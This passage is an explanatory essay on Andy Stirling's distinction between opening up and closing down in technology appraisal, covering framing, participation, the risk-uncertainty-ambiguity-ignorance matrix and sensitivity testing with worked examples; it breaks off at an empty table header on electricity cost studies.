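# Opening up and closing down in technology appraisal

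## What technology appraisal is and the two kinds of advice it gives

Technology appraisal means gathering and producing knowledge to inform decisions about a technology, such as whether to license a pesticide, build a dam, fund a line of vaccine research or change the rules for nuclear power. Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups all do it. The best-known official form, technology assessment, began in the United States in the 1960s, partly because of fierce disputes over civilian nuclear energy. Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. *New Models of Technology Assessment for Development* (Ely, Van Zwanenberg and Stirling, 2011) recounts that supporters hoped for unbiased analysis, in which analysts would forecast the consequences of a technology and leave the choice among policies to politicians. Critics replied that no assessment could be neutral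 in that way, because somebody has to decide which problem to study, which effects to count and how to weigh one against another. Congress cut off the Office's money in 1995, but the criticism of technology assessment continued.

Andy Stirling, a researcher on technology policy at the University of Sussex, developed one of the most widely used responses to that criticism. He distinguishes between "closing down", where appraisers report a single recommendation and leave the choices behind it unexamined, and "opening up", where they report how the best course changes with those choices.

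### Appraisal, commitment and framing

*Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007) defines appraisal as the social processes through which people gather and produce knowledge to inform decisions and wider institutional commitments. This deliberately broad definition covers cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment, public health monitoring, official inquiries, citizens' panels, farmers' experience, pressure groups' campaigns, and even plays and novels.

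Commitment is the decision, investment or rule that follows appraisal and binds people to a course. When a regulator reviews the evidence on a pesticide and then licenses it, the review is appraisal and the licence is commitment. Stirling (2008) draws this distinction in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*. A study that informs a government need not arrive at one course, though people often assume it must because the government usually has to settle on one. The distinction also matters because commitments are hard to undo. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, gives light-water reactors, narrow-gauge railways and the QWERTY keyboard as cases in which an early choice crowded out the alternatives.

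Framing means the choices of question, options, boundaries, measures and assumptions that shape what an appraisal finds. The simplest example is the wording of the question. When a parent asks a shop assistant whether a particular child's car seat is safe, the assistant can say yes if it meets the legal standard. If the parent asks whether the same seat is the safest option, the assistant has to compare it with the other seats in the shop, and perhaps with taking the train, and the answer may be no.

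Regulators might ask whether anyone needs a new product, or what would be best, safest, safe enough or tolerable. Stirling complains that they routinely ask instead whether the product is "not worse than current worst practice", a test it could pass while failing all the others.

Some framing choices are made in the arithmetic, where few readers look for them. Cost-benefit analysts discount the future by dividing a loss that falls *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 1 per cent, £1 million of damage a century from now counts as about £370,000 today, and at 5 per cent as about £7,600. An analyst who picks the higher rate has very nearly decided that the damage does not matter, and may report that choice in a single line of an appendix.

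Framing also determines what people see as the problem. Stirling and colleagues summarise Lyla Mehta's research on Kutch, a dry district of western India, where state planners treated the water shortage as natural and many people blamed dwindling rain. On that view, the obvious remedy was to bring in river water from the Sardar Sarovar dam. But rainfall records for the 60 years before 1997 show erratic swings and no evidence of a change in the overall rate. Mehta's account starts instead with poor management and the misuse of water by large farmers. This makes rainwater harvesting a serious candidate and weakens the case for the dam, which stood to benefit about two per cent of Kutch. Her account has its own framing, which gives priority to poorer cultivators and herders. But framings can include factual claims that are wrong, and these still need checking, as anyone can do here with the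 rainfall record.

### Closing down and opening up

Analysts close an appraisal down by taking one framing, often the one that came with the commission, assessing the options under it, and reporting the option that comes out best. They do not explore in any detail how the result would change under a different framing. Stirling calls the result unitary and prescriptive advice, meaning that it recommends one course or a very small set. Stirling and colleagues grant that this advice has an obvious merit, since it gives decision-makers both a recommendation and a justification for following it.

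Analysts open up an appraisal by assessing the options under several framings that reasonable people hold, then reporting which options look best under each framing and why. Their advice is plural and conditional because it presents several defensible courses of action and states the assumptions attached to each.

Ely and colleagues recommend starting an assessment from a problem, such as insect damage to cotton, rather than from a product already chosen, such as the first generation of Bt cotton, a crop with a gene for making its own insecticide. Suppose a ministry's analysts do this and compare Bt cotton, heavier spraying, and integrated pest management, which combines field monitoring, natural predators and sparing use of chemicals. If they close down, they might simply recommend planting Bt cotton. If they open up, they might report that Bt cotton does best if the aim is yield over the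 next few seasons and seed stays cheap, but that integrated pest management does best if the aim is to limit small farmers' cash spending, or if the insects are likely to evolve resistance soon. They might add that heavier spraying does not do best under any of the framings they tried.

Plural advice can still rule an option out, because an option can do badly under every framing tried. This answers the common objection that plural advice amounts to "anything goes". Ely and colleagues go further and claim that such a rejection deserves more confidence than an ordinary one, since the option failed from a wide range of viewpoints and not only from the analysts' own. That seems right, but somebody has to choose which framings to try and which to dismiss as unreasonable. That choice is itself a framing, though readers can see more of it in an opened-up appraisal.

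Stirling and colleagues concede that opening up may look like a daunting addition to already demanding work. Ely and colleagues think it could be cheaper, because analysts who don't claim to have a definitive answer need not spend years defending one, but they haven't measured this. Their three main cases cost from about $15,000 to $15 million. They acknowledge that the effect of these exercises on policy is very hard to establish, because nobody can say what would have happened without them.

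### Expert analysis and public participation

In *Opening up or closing down?*, Stirling (2005) argued that analytic and participatory approaches raise similar problems of framing and justification, and that practitioners of both had neglected the choice between opening up and closing down. He rejected the assumption that experts close questions down and the public opens them up.

Cost-benefit analysis can open up appraisal, although critics of technocracy often treat it as the model of a closed method. An economist studying a dam can run the same model under several discount rates, river-flow forecasts and values for flooded common land, and publish all the results. Readers can then see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Sensitivity analysis, which varies assumptions to see whether a result changes, is well suited to this. So are scenario analysis and multicriteria mapping, an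 interview method that records how each participant's ranking of options depends on criteria, scores and weights.

Citizens' panels can do the opposite. In a citizens' jury, organisers set a question and choose lay jurors, who hear and cross-examine expert witnesses and then give a judgement. Stirling and colleagues describe a jury that met in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in 2001 under the name Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict". The state government, supported by the World Bank and the British aid ministry, planned to develop competitive commercial farming under a programme called Vision 2020, and genetically modified crops were a key component. Poor farmers had had no say in the plan, so the organisers chose 19 jurors mainly from marginalised groups. Most were from dalit (low-caste) or adivasi (tribal) backgrounds, and a majority were women. The jurors watched short films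 about several possible farming futures and heard 13 witnesses, including representatives of the state government and the seed company Monsanto. After several days they rejected Vision 2020, along with genetically modified crops, contract farming and machinery that displaces labour.

British and Indian officials attacked the process as rigged, as did the directors of the two British institutes that had helped to convene it. A later online discussion was more favourable. Stirling and colleagues report from it that the jury had opened a previously closed debate, and that the unrepresentative choice of jurors was justified by who had been left out before. They also report that the organisers, by aiming at a single verdict, had edited out dissent among the jurors when they could have set out the separate lines of argument. Some of the writers belonged to one of the convening institutes, which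 is a reason to treat the favourable findings with care and perhaps to trust the criticism more. The case also shows that a jury of people whom officials usually ignore can stir up public debate even when its own verdict is closed.

Participation does not have to end in consensus. From 1996, the International HIV/AIDS Alliance and local organisations in developing countries asked community members to identify what made them vulnerable to infection, using tools such as social maps, ranking exercises and flow charts of causes. Facilitators compared the views of different groups without trying to settle on one "community view". The projects that followed went well beyond awareness campaigns. Stirling argues that organised public engagement that presses for consensus can obstruct real participation as much as any narrow risk assessment.

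### Breadth of inputs and openness of outputs

An appraisal is broad if it takes in a wide range of options, issues, knowledge and perspectives. It is open if it gives decision-makers a range of conclusions. Fuchs (2024), in *Unlocking participation*, a thesis on how these processes work in emerging technologies, stresses that Stirling's distinction between inputs and outputs draws attention to whether differences between the voices heard at the start are sustained to the end. Breadth and openness tend to go together, since more participants usually bring more views, but either can occur without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

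The traditional cost-benefit study of a large dam is narrow and closed. The analysts consider one project and no alternatives. They value what already has a market price, so irrigated land counts for more than common land and men's economic activities for more than women's, and they leave out livelihoods outside the market. Then they calculate the balance of costs and benefits.

If the economist in the earlier example reruns such a model under many assumptions and publishes the spread of results, the appraisal becomes open but stays narrow. This is a real improvement and takes little extra work, but a loss that nobody thought to include in the model will be missing from every run.

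World Wide Views on Global Warming was broad and mostly closed. The Danish Board of Technology coordinated it in 38 countries, where groups of citizens read balanced information on climate change, deliberated for several hours and voted on standard questions. The results went to the United Nations climate negotiations in Copenhagen. The exercise's breadth came from its participants. The organisers fixed the questions beforehand, although participants could add recommendations in their own words. Ely and colleagues, who advocate opening up, nevertheless praise the exercise for giving policymakers "a clear and resounding mandate to act" on the points where citizens agreed. A single message is an accurate summary when people from very different places do agree.

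A workshop on the future of herding in Ethiopia, held in December 2006, came close to being a broad and open appraisal. Participants built four scenarios, including an export boom, local processing of milk and meat, and a large-scale move out of herding into other work. They tested each against shocks such as conflict, climate change, economic collapse and outbreaks of disease. They singled out none as the best, and concluded that each suited some people in some places, that the riskier export scenario needed others alongside it, and that all four required the same first steps, including roads between small market towns and basic schooling. Breadth is a matter of degree, though, and Stirling and colleagues admit that the group was small and short of time, and that a meeting in a herding area, or one with more women, would probably have suggested different things.

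In a passage that Fuchs quotes from the 2008 article, Stirling expects broad and open appraisals to be difficult to manage because of the number and complexity of their elements, and broad and closed ones to provoke disputes over exactly where the closure occurred. The Andhra Pradesh jury fits the second prediction well. Some observers called that jury narrow and closed while others called it broad and open, which shows that the labels depend partly on who applies them.

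### Three reasons for doing an appraisal

Whether an appraisal opens up or closes down depends a good deal on why someone wanted it. Stirling and colleagues distinguish three rationales, which they take from Daniel Fiorino, a scholar of environmental policy. Under a *normative* rationale, appraisal should be fair, inclusive or rigorous because that is the right way to do it. Under a *substantive* rationale, it should lead to good results, judged against aims that people can defend in public, such as better health or less pollution. Under an *instrumental* rationale, it should lead to a result that a particular party already favours.

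A city might hold hearings on a waste incinerator for normative, substantive or instrumental reasons. The normative reason is that residents have a right to be heard. The substantive reason is that residents know things about traffic and smells that the consultants do not. The instrumental reason is that a site officials chose last year will meet less resistance after a consultation. The same hearing can serve all three purposes, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which one dominates. These kinds of reasons also apply to risk assessment. A risk assessor may value rigour for its own sake, want to prevent illness, or be producing a document to defend the site. Opponents have instrumental reasons too, as when a pressure group commissions a study to stop a project.

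Instrumental use is linked to closing down because a sponsor who has already settled on an outcome wants a justification for it, which unitary advice supplies. Plural advice sets out the conditions under which another option would be better, and so gives opponents arguments against the sponsor's choice. Sponsors can also need justification when they have no preferred outcome. An official who is indifferent between two sites, for example, may still want one authoritative recommendation to point to if the decision goes badly. Stirling and colleagues cover both situations when they write of appraisal that justifies particular decisions, or decision-making in general.

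Closing down need not serve powerful incumbents, though they come close to defining it that way. They acknowledge that a shortage of time or money can justify limiting both breadth and openness. The instrumental motive also sometimes favours opening up, because a group whose preferred option nobody is considering gains from a wider debate. The Andhra Pradesh jury was partly advocacy of that kind. Instrumental use favours closing down most strongly when the sponsor's preferred option is already ahead.

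### Where the idea came from

One source of these ideas is the British scholar David Collingridge, who described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could easily change it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Stirling and colleagues also cite his work for the idea that appraisal serves to justify decisions. Another source is Brian Wynne, who earned a doctorate in science before studying science as a social institution. His 1975 critique of technology assessment, published three years after the Office of Technology Assessment was founded, pointed to the unstated assumptions behind supposedly neutral studies.

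Stirling came to the subject from activism. *Challenging Power, Constructing Boundaries, and Confronting Anxieties* (Kattirtzi and Stirling, 2018), an interview, describes how he began a degree in astrophysics at Edinburgh, shifted towards the sociology of knowledge, and then worked in the peace movement and, until 1990, at Greenpeace. He then went to Sussex, where he admired research on nuclear economics that was more damaging than Greenpeace's own and less openly hostile. He names Wynne among the people who brought critical study of science into difficult areas of policy. The distinction between opening up and closing down applies as readily to a campaign group's one-sided study as to a ministry's, though Stirling openly wants to challenge incumbents, and a sceptic could take his history as a sign that opening up is a device for challengers of established industries.

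He developed the idea over several papers. In 1997 he published work on multicriteria mapping and on comparative studies of energy options, which were individually precise but varied widely in their results. In 1999 he and Sue Mayer applied the mapping method to genetically modified crops. By 2003 he was writing of "plural and conditional" advice and distinguishing four states of incomplete knowledge: risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. The contrast between opening up and closing down became the main theme of the 2005 chapter. The 2007 paper added the four combinations of breadth and openness, and the 2008 article contains the version of the argument that most later writers cite.

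Fuchs, who reviewed those later writers, found the concept in research on energy, cities, sustainability and even computing. She proposes amending it to recognize that people who open up one topic tend to close down others at the same time, and that neither state lasts. Stirling had already allowed that opening and closing may happen in different places at different times. On Fuchs's reading, an appraiser who gives plural advice has still decided, for the moment, which differences are worth reporting.

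## Telling risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance apart

Before appraisers decide which differences to report, they need to know where the differences come from. Two experts on a dam may disagree about how often it will fail, or about whether a flooded burial ground counts as a loss. River records may settle the first disagreement but not the second. Every conventional risk assessment needs a list of outcomes and a probability for each, and Stirling uses these two requirements to build a matrix for sorting such cases.

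Risk assessors multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a factory boiler has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a leak costing £10,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a burst costing £1 million. Each contributes £1,000, so the expected loss is £2,000 a year. The accuracy of that figure depends on the probabilities and the list of outcomes. Stirling and colleagues point out that knowledge of each can be complete or incomplete, which gives four combinations.

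### The two axes and the four states

In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) puts knowledge of likelihoods on the vertical axis and knowledge of outcomes on the horizontal one.

| | Outcomes seem well known | Outcomes seem problematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods seem well known** | Risk: familiar diseases | Ambiguity: disputed harms of genetically modified crops |
| **Likelihoods seem problematic** | Uncertainty: flood damage, cancer from a chemical | Ignorance: ozone depletion and BSE, in their early stages |

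Appraisers face *risk*, in this narrow sense, when they have good grounds for confidence in both the outcomes and their probabilities. Stirling's examples in a 2010 article for *Nature* include the epidemiology of familiar diseases, road and airline safety statistics, and consumer products in normal use. The boiler belongs here too if it is a common model with a long record. Even in these fields, he warns, an unforeseen possibility or too much averaging can make the numbers misleading. A side-effect rate for a whole population can hide a small group that reacts badly.

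Under *uncertainty*, people agree about what might happen but have no firm basis for a single set of probabilities. For example, toxicologists may agree that cancer is the harm to look for, and may have data from animals given large doses. But two models can fit those data equally well and give very different cancer rates at the small doses people receive.

*Ambiguity* is disagreement about the outcomes themselves: which ones matter, and how to define, divide, measure or value them. As Stirling describes it, much of the argument over genetically modified crops is about what counts as harm. Some critics are concerned about human health, others about wild plants, indigenous food cultures, small farmers' livelihoods or who owns the patents. Agreeing on the probability of one of these harms would not settle concerns about the others. In *Uncertainty and Risk*, Bammer and Smithson give illicit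 drugs as another example. One person sees young people breaking the law, another sees a medical problem, and a third asks why society made some drugs illegal and not others. A study of which treatments work best would help the second person more than the third.

Under *ignorance*, people cannot fully characterise either the outcomes or their probabilities, so they must expect surprises, good or bad. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in fridges and spray cans, seemed inert and harmless. Nobody had considered that they might damage the ozone layer, so nobody had estimated the probability. Stirling says much the same of BSE, the cattle disease that spread through animal feed and reached people through food by routes that experts had not expected.

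The label "ignorance" fits only the early part of the histories of chlorofluorocarbons and BSE. Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone, and from then on regulators knew what harm was possible, though its size and likelihood were disputed. In 1989, seven years before doctors identified the human disease, a committee advising the British government considered whether BSE could spread to people and wrongly judged it unlikely. Stirling himself notes that dissenters gave early warnings in both cases, so the failure was partly that officials were unwilling to listen.

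### Three questions to ask of a dispute

Appraisers can apply these definitions by asking whether the parties agree on the list of outcomes, whether agreeing on probabilities would end their dispute, and whether the dispute would continue after the event. For example, a seed company and an organic farmer might quarrel over a genetically modified oilseed rape whose pollen may reach the farmer's fields.

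*Do the parties agree on the list of outcomes?* The parties can best find out by writing their lists separately, before anyone mentions a number. The company lists yields, herbicide use and the spread of the gene into weeds. The farmer adds the loss of her organic certificate. If the company had not thought of the certificate and accepts it once told, the list grows and the parties have removed a little ignorance. If the company replies that the regulator should not consider a private certifier's rules, they have found an ambiguity.

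*Would agreed probabilities end the dispute?* If both sides knew exactly how much pollen crosses at every distance, they could settle how wide a strip of bare ground must be to keep crossing below a level they both accept. A dispute that this would end is about likelihoods. It counts as risk if field trials already give a firm basis for the figure, and as uncertainty if they don't. If the two sides would still disagree, something about the outcomes divides them.

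*Would the dispute survive the event?* Ten years later, tests find the gene in 1 per cent of the farmer's harvest, and both sides accept the result. The company says nobody has suffered, since the grain is safe to eat, but the farmer says her crop is ruined. A dispute that continues after both sides agree on what happened is the clearest sign of ambiguity.

This last test works only if everyone agrees on what happened. Residents and engineers may argue for decades about whether an incinerator caused a cluster of asthma cases because the evidence of cause is poor, even though they agree that asthma is a harm. Their dispute continues after the event, but it is still about uncertainty.

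People can also agree on the possible outcomes and their probabilities but disagree about how to value them. Two ministers may agree that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, and on how many people would die, but differ on whether that is tolerable. Stirling treats the choice between asking "is this tolerable?" and asking "what is safest?" as a matter of ambiguity, so the ministers' disagreement also counts as ambiguity. The horizontal axis therefore covers how people value outcomes as well as which outcomes they list.

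None of the three questions detects ignorance directly, since two parties can agree on a list that omits what matters most. Bammer and Smithson observe that people generally recognise unknown unknowns only in retrospect. Their example is the belief that all drug users came from dysfunctional homes, which lasted until ordinary parents began to speak out. Appraisers can look in advance for conditions that make surprise more likely or more harmful. For chemicals, Stirling suggests checking how far a substance travels, how long it lasts and whether it builds up in living things.

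### Judgements about knowledge

A single technology usually involves several of these states at once. Stirling and colleagues find all four in vaccination. Many side effects are a matter of risk because health services have counted them. It may be uncertain whether malnutrition or other infections change a child's response to a vaccine. New kinds of vaccine may also act in ways nobody has thought of, which is a matter of ignorance.

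Their example of ambiguity is an oral polio campaign in northern Nigeria. The World Health Organization and the federal government presented it as a way to eradicate a disease, but Muslim and state spokespeople and many villagers rejected it as part of a wider effort to limit the vitality and autonomy of northern Muslims. Some parents in West Africa also believed that the vaccine caused sterility. That was a factual claim about a specific outcome, which laboratories could test, but the tests could not settle who should set health priorities in northern Nigeria.

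Because the states mix in this way, Stirling calls the matrix a heuristic, not a taxonomy. He also insists that the quadrants reflect how confident somebody is in a body of knowledge, on which people can reasonably differ, rather than objective classes of problem. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, which applies the matrix to outbreaks, describes the same disease appearing as manageable risk at one moment while ignorance prevails at another, "even if unacknowledged". Planners in a capital city and people living through an outbreak may also judge the disease differently at the same time.

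If placing a question in a quadrant is a judgement, that judgement can be a bad one. In 2007 Stirling and colleagues gave as an example of neglected uncertainty the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause bowel disease and autism in a vulnerable minority of children. Large studies, some of them published before 2007, have found no link between the vaccine and autism. Stirling also lists tobacco, asbestos and lead in petrol among the cases in which interested parties, including companies, used uncertainty for their own ends. Anyone who calls a question uncertain should therefore be ready to say what evidence is missing and what would change their mind.

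The opposite mistake is to treat uncertainty as risk. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* compares the models that nuclear regulators used with what happened. The models suggested less than one large release of radioactivity per million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Counting Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, he puts the observed rate at worse than one per 4,000 reactor-years. Four releases at that rate imply about 16,000 reactor-years of experience, over which the models would predict fewer than 0.016 releases.

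His comparison has weaknesses. It pools very different reactor designs, and it counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately although one tsunami caused them all. Counting them as a single accident halves the observed rate to about one in 8,000, but that is still more than a hundred times the modelled rate.

### Can a probability always be assigned?

A Bayesian statistician would instead conclude from the nuclear figures that the modellers had bad probabilities, and that the accidents gave them reason to adopt better ones. The wider objection is that the matrix's lower row is unnecessary. Stirling quotes the claim that "it is always possible to obtain a probability", and the case for it is stronger than he acknowledges.

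Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, measured by the bets a person would accept. A person can say which bets look fair even when evidence is thin. The main constraint is that the bets be consistent with one another. Suppose an official is willing to sell two tickets for 40p each. One pays £1 if a new pesticide harms bees, and the other pays £1 if it does not. A gambler who buys both spends 80p and collects £1 whatever happens. The official can avoid such a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £1, as probabilities must add up to 1.

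Decisions imply probabilities too. A project might gain £60 million if it proves harmless and lose £40 million if it proves harmful. If the probability of harm is *p*, the average result in millions of pounds is 60(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 60 − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. A minister who cares only about the average and approves the project has acted as if *p* were below 0.6, even if they refuse to write down a number.

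Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but replies that several assignments may be equally defensible and that no calculation can combine them into one objective value. This reply has most force when the defensible estimates fall on both sides of the point at which the decision changes. If defensible estimates for the project run from 0.3 to 0.8, appraisers who publish an average of 0.55 have recommended approval and hidden the fact that some estimates support refusal. But if they run only from 0.1 to 0.4, the disagreement makes no difference to this decision, and appraisers can say so. *Risk-based principles for defining and managing water security* also warns that probabilities going beyond the evidence can make total uncertainty look smaller than it is, and leave managers with plans that fail when the estimates prove wrong.

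A Bayesian might answer by weighting each expert's estimate and taking the average, but people can disagree about the weights too. A better answer is that estimates converge as evidence accumulates. For a new technology, though, the evidence may arrive only after a government has committed to it.

Stirling and his colleagues quote Bruno de Finetti's remark that probability "does not exist" as a description of strict uncertainty. De Finetti, an Italian probability theorist and one of the founders of the Bayesian view, meant that all probabilities, even those for dice, are people's degrees of belief rather than properties of the world. That agrees with Stirling's claim that uncertainty is a state of knowledge, but it gives him no reason to decline to assign a probability.

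Bayesians need a clear statement to attach a probability to. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a document from the European Food Safety Authority, describes uncertainty as "literally unquantifiable" when assessors cannot define the question well. For example, "Will this crop harm the countryside?" has no probability until somebody says what would count as harm. The guidance also allows that assessors may be unable to quantify their uncertainty about part of a well-defined question with the evidence available at the time. Many Bayesians would dispute this second point, but the first is hard to reject, and it is enough to show that ambiguity is a different problem from a lack of probabilities.

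### How the list changes the number

A small example tests both positions. Suppose appraisers have no reason to think one outcome of a new technology more likely than another, so they give each outcome on their list the same probability. The probability of harm then depends on how many kinds of harm they list, even though they have learned nothing more about the technology. If the list is "no harm, harm", the probability of harm is 1/2. If the list is "no harm, accident, misuse", it is 2/3. With *k* kinds of harm, it is *k*/(*k* + 1), so nine kinds give 90 per cent.

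A consultant could turn approval into refusal by splitting one line of a table into two. For the project described above, a probability of 1/2 gives an average gain of £10 million, and 2/3 gives an average loss of about £6.7 million.

Few Bayesians today would defend equal weights as a mechanical rule. They would point out that accident and misuse together make up harm, so anyone who gave harm a probability of 1/2 should divide that half between them, perhaps as 1/4 and 1/4. Giving both 1/2 and 2/3 for the same event is as inconsistent as selling the official's two tickets. This objection defeats the careless version of the calculation, but someone who starts from the longer list can also be consistent, by keeping 2/3 when the list gets shorter. Consistency rules out switching between the two numbers but doesn't determine which to adopt, which is very close to Stirling's claim.

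His point has less force when there is good evidence. Suppose a trial produces a result ten times as likely if the technology is harmless as if it is harmful. Someone who initially put the probability of harm at 1/2 had even odds, which fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 0.09. Someone who put it at 2/3 had odds of 2 to 1, which fall to 1 to 5, a probability of about 0.17. They still disagree, but both would now approve the project. Uncertainty in the strict sense matters most when evidence is scarce, and good evidence can move a question out of that quadrant.

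The example also shows that the two axes are not fully independent, since how people divide outcomes can influence the probabilities they give. A developer may object that misuse is the user's fault and should not be on the list. Whether it belongs there is a matter of ambiguity. Once everyone agrees that accident and misuse both count as harm, the remaining question of how likely they are is a matter of uncertainty.

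Bayesians are right that one person making one decision can always use a probability, and perhaps should. But appraisers write for ministers, companies and citizens who may start from different probabilities, and choosing one starting point for all of them would close the question down.

### Three meanings of "ambiguity"

The matrix's vocabulary will confuse readers from economics. Since Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, decision theorists have used "ambiguity" to mean unknown probabilities, which are classed as "uncertainty" in the matrix.

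Ellsberg imagined two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people choose the urn with the known mixture when offered a prize for drawing red, and choose it again when the same prize is for drawing black. If they had assigned a single probability to each colour in the unknown urn, the first choice would imply that they put the chance of red below 1/2, and the second that they put the chance of black below 1/2. But the two chances must add up to 1. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, but on Stirling's matrix the unknown urn is a clear case of uncertainty, because everyone agrees on what the outcomes are and which one wins the prize.

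Engineers and risk managers often use "ambiguity" in yet another way. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) take it to mean vagueness, rival interpretations or inconsistent definitions. They class it as a kind of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with better data or models. Aleatory uncertainty, by contrast, is natural variation that remains even with complete information, such as the differing lifetimes of identical components. Like Stirling, they treat ignorance as a separate category.

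The definitions overlap, but they lead to different advice. If two engineers use "flood damage" to mean different things, a clearer definition may end their disagreement. The seed company and the organic farmer already understand each other, so more data and better definitions would only show more exactly where they differ.

Stirling says the names of the states matter less than the distinctions between them. He prefers "incertitude" as the general word because people already use "uncertainty" for quantities expressed as simple risk figures. Anyone comparing appraisals from different fields should check definitions first, since "high ambiguity" may refer to quite different problems in two reports.

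### Rival classifications

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the American economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight held that a measurable uncertainty is so unlike an unmeasurable one that it is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". His example was the champagne maker, who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A company launching a new product has no such record to go on. Knight wanted to explain profit, which he saw as the reward for bearing uncertainties that nobody can insure. His distinction covers only the matrix's vertical axis and doesn't account for disagreement about what counts as a loss.

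Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, and colleagues at the International Risk Governance Council proposed a scheme closer to Stirling's. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* reports that the scheme sorts risk problems into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous. Stirling's matrix has no quadrant for complex problems, in which many causes interact and are hard to trace, and Renn's scheme has no separate category for ignorance. According to *Integrated Environmental Health Impact Assessment for Risk Governance Purposes*, the council allows complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity to vary by degree and to combine, much as Stirling does with his states.

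The two schemes differ on how to handle ambiguity. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* summarises four strategies from Terje Aven and Renn: linear, informed, precautionary and discursive. The discursive strategy uses dialogue to build consensus and resolve differences in values. Stirling doubts that such differences can always be resolved, citing Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining preferences, and would have appraisers record them.

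John Kay and Mervyn King, two British economists, revived Knight's distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They call uncertainty resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or represent it with a known probability distribution, and radical otherwise. They want decision-makers to begin by asking what is going on, and they distrust probabilities that experts invent to fill gaps in knowledge. Radical uncertainty is a useful category for guarding against false precision, but it groups together problems that need different treatment, such as a firm's inability to estimate demand for its product and a disagreement between two communities about whether the product is a benefit.

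The table gives a rough translation between the schemes.

| Stirling's matrix | Knight | Decision theory after Ellsberg | Renn and colleagues | Kay and King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk | Risk | Simple, sometimes complex | Resolvable uncertainty |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Ambiguity | Uncertain | Radical uncertainty |
| Ambiguity | No separate term | No separate term | Ambiguous | Partly radical uncertainty |
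| Ignorance | No separate term | Usually outside the model | No separate class | Radical uncertainty |

Other writers reject the idea that precaution lies beyond risk. *The Idea of Precaution* starts its classification from certainty, where damage is sure to occur or sure not to, and treats a precautionary situation as one type of risk situation. Stirling thinks it is a mistake to handle precaution in probabilistic terms at all. Part of this disagreement is about the word "risk", which he uses more narrowly than most people do.

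The matrix also leaves out strategic uncertainty and taboos, both of which Ha-Duong (2012) includes in *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments*. Strategic uncertainty arises when an outcome depends on what other people choose, as when one country's best climate policy depends on whether its neighbours cut their emissions. An appraiser can class this as uncertainty in the matrix, but that hides the possibility that the neighbours will change their plans once they read the appraisal. Taboos keep people from asking about things they could find out. A taboo can look like ignorance to outsiders, though someone involved may already know the answer.

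## Testing whether a conclusion depends on how the question was framed

Sorting a dispute into one of the four states shows where it comes from, but not whether it matters to the decision. Two ministers may disagree about the value of a flooded burial ground and both still prefer the smaller dam. Appraisers can find out whether a disagreement matters by changing the framing and checking whether the ranking of the options changes.

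### How to run the test

Appraisers should first write their conclusion as a ranking, such as "gas is better than wind", because it is easy to tell when a ranking has been overturned. They should then list the choices behind it. Stirling and colleagues give a checklist of these choices, which includes drawing boundaries, defining options, discounting the future, setting baselines and deciding which disciplines to include. For citizens' panels, they add how questions are phrased, how participants are recruited and the facilitator's style.

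The hardest step is to set reasonable bounds for each choice, because an analyst can overturn or preserve almost any ranking by widening or narrowing them. A workable rule is to admit an assumption if somebody defends it openly with reasons and no established fact contradicts it. This rule admits a discount rate of 1 per cent but excludes the belief that rainfall in Kutch had declined, which the records contradict.

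The appraisers then vary each choice within its bounds, applying the same change to every option, and record whether the ranking of the options changes or only the size of the gap between them. Suppose a government is choosing between a gas plant that costs £80 million to build and run and a wind farm that costs £120 million. Fifty years from now, the gas plant's emissions will do £100 million of damage at home and another £100 million abroad. The appraisers discounted at 5 per cent and counted only the damage at home. Some critics want a rate of 3 per cent, and others want to count the damage abroad. The table shows the gas plant's total cost, for comparison with the wind farm's £120 million.

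| Discount rate | Damage at home only | Damage at home and abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | £88.7 million | £97.4 million |
| 3 per cent | £102.8 million | £125.6 million |

Either change alone narrows the gap but leaves gas ahead; making both changes puts wind ahead. Appraisers who varied one assumption at a time would wrongly report that the ranking was robust. Many people would make both changes, since someone who cares about distant generations may well care about distant countries too.

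Testing every combination of ten choices with two settings each takes 1,024 runs. A computer can manage that many, but it is too many for a citizens' panel, whose organisers can instead test the combinations that real people hold.

Appraisers can also report the point at which the ranking of options changes. Here wind overtakes gas when the discount rate falls below about 1.9 per cent if only damage at home counts, or about 3.3 per cent if damage abroad counts too. Readers can then see which option ranks higher at the rate they think is right.

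### Sixty-three studies of electricity

Energy is a good field for this test because analysts have compared the same few options many times. Stirling and colleagues present a chart of results from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of electricity. Sundqvist and Soderholm (2002), in *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation*, describe what appears to be the same set of studies.

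The studies try to put a price on external costs, meaning harm that a power producer does to other people without paying for it, such as lung disease caused by smoke. Sundqvist and Soderholm looked for studies that estimated the total external cost of a unit of electricity. They left out studies of a single effect, such as global warming, and a few others they could not obtain. The table gives the estimates in US cents per kilowatt-hour at 1998 prices.

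| Source | Estimates | Lowest | Highest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
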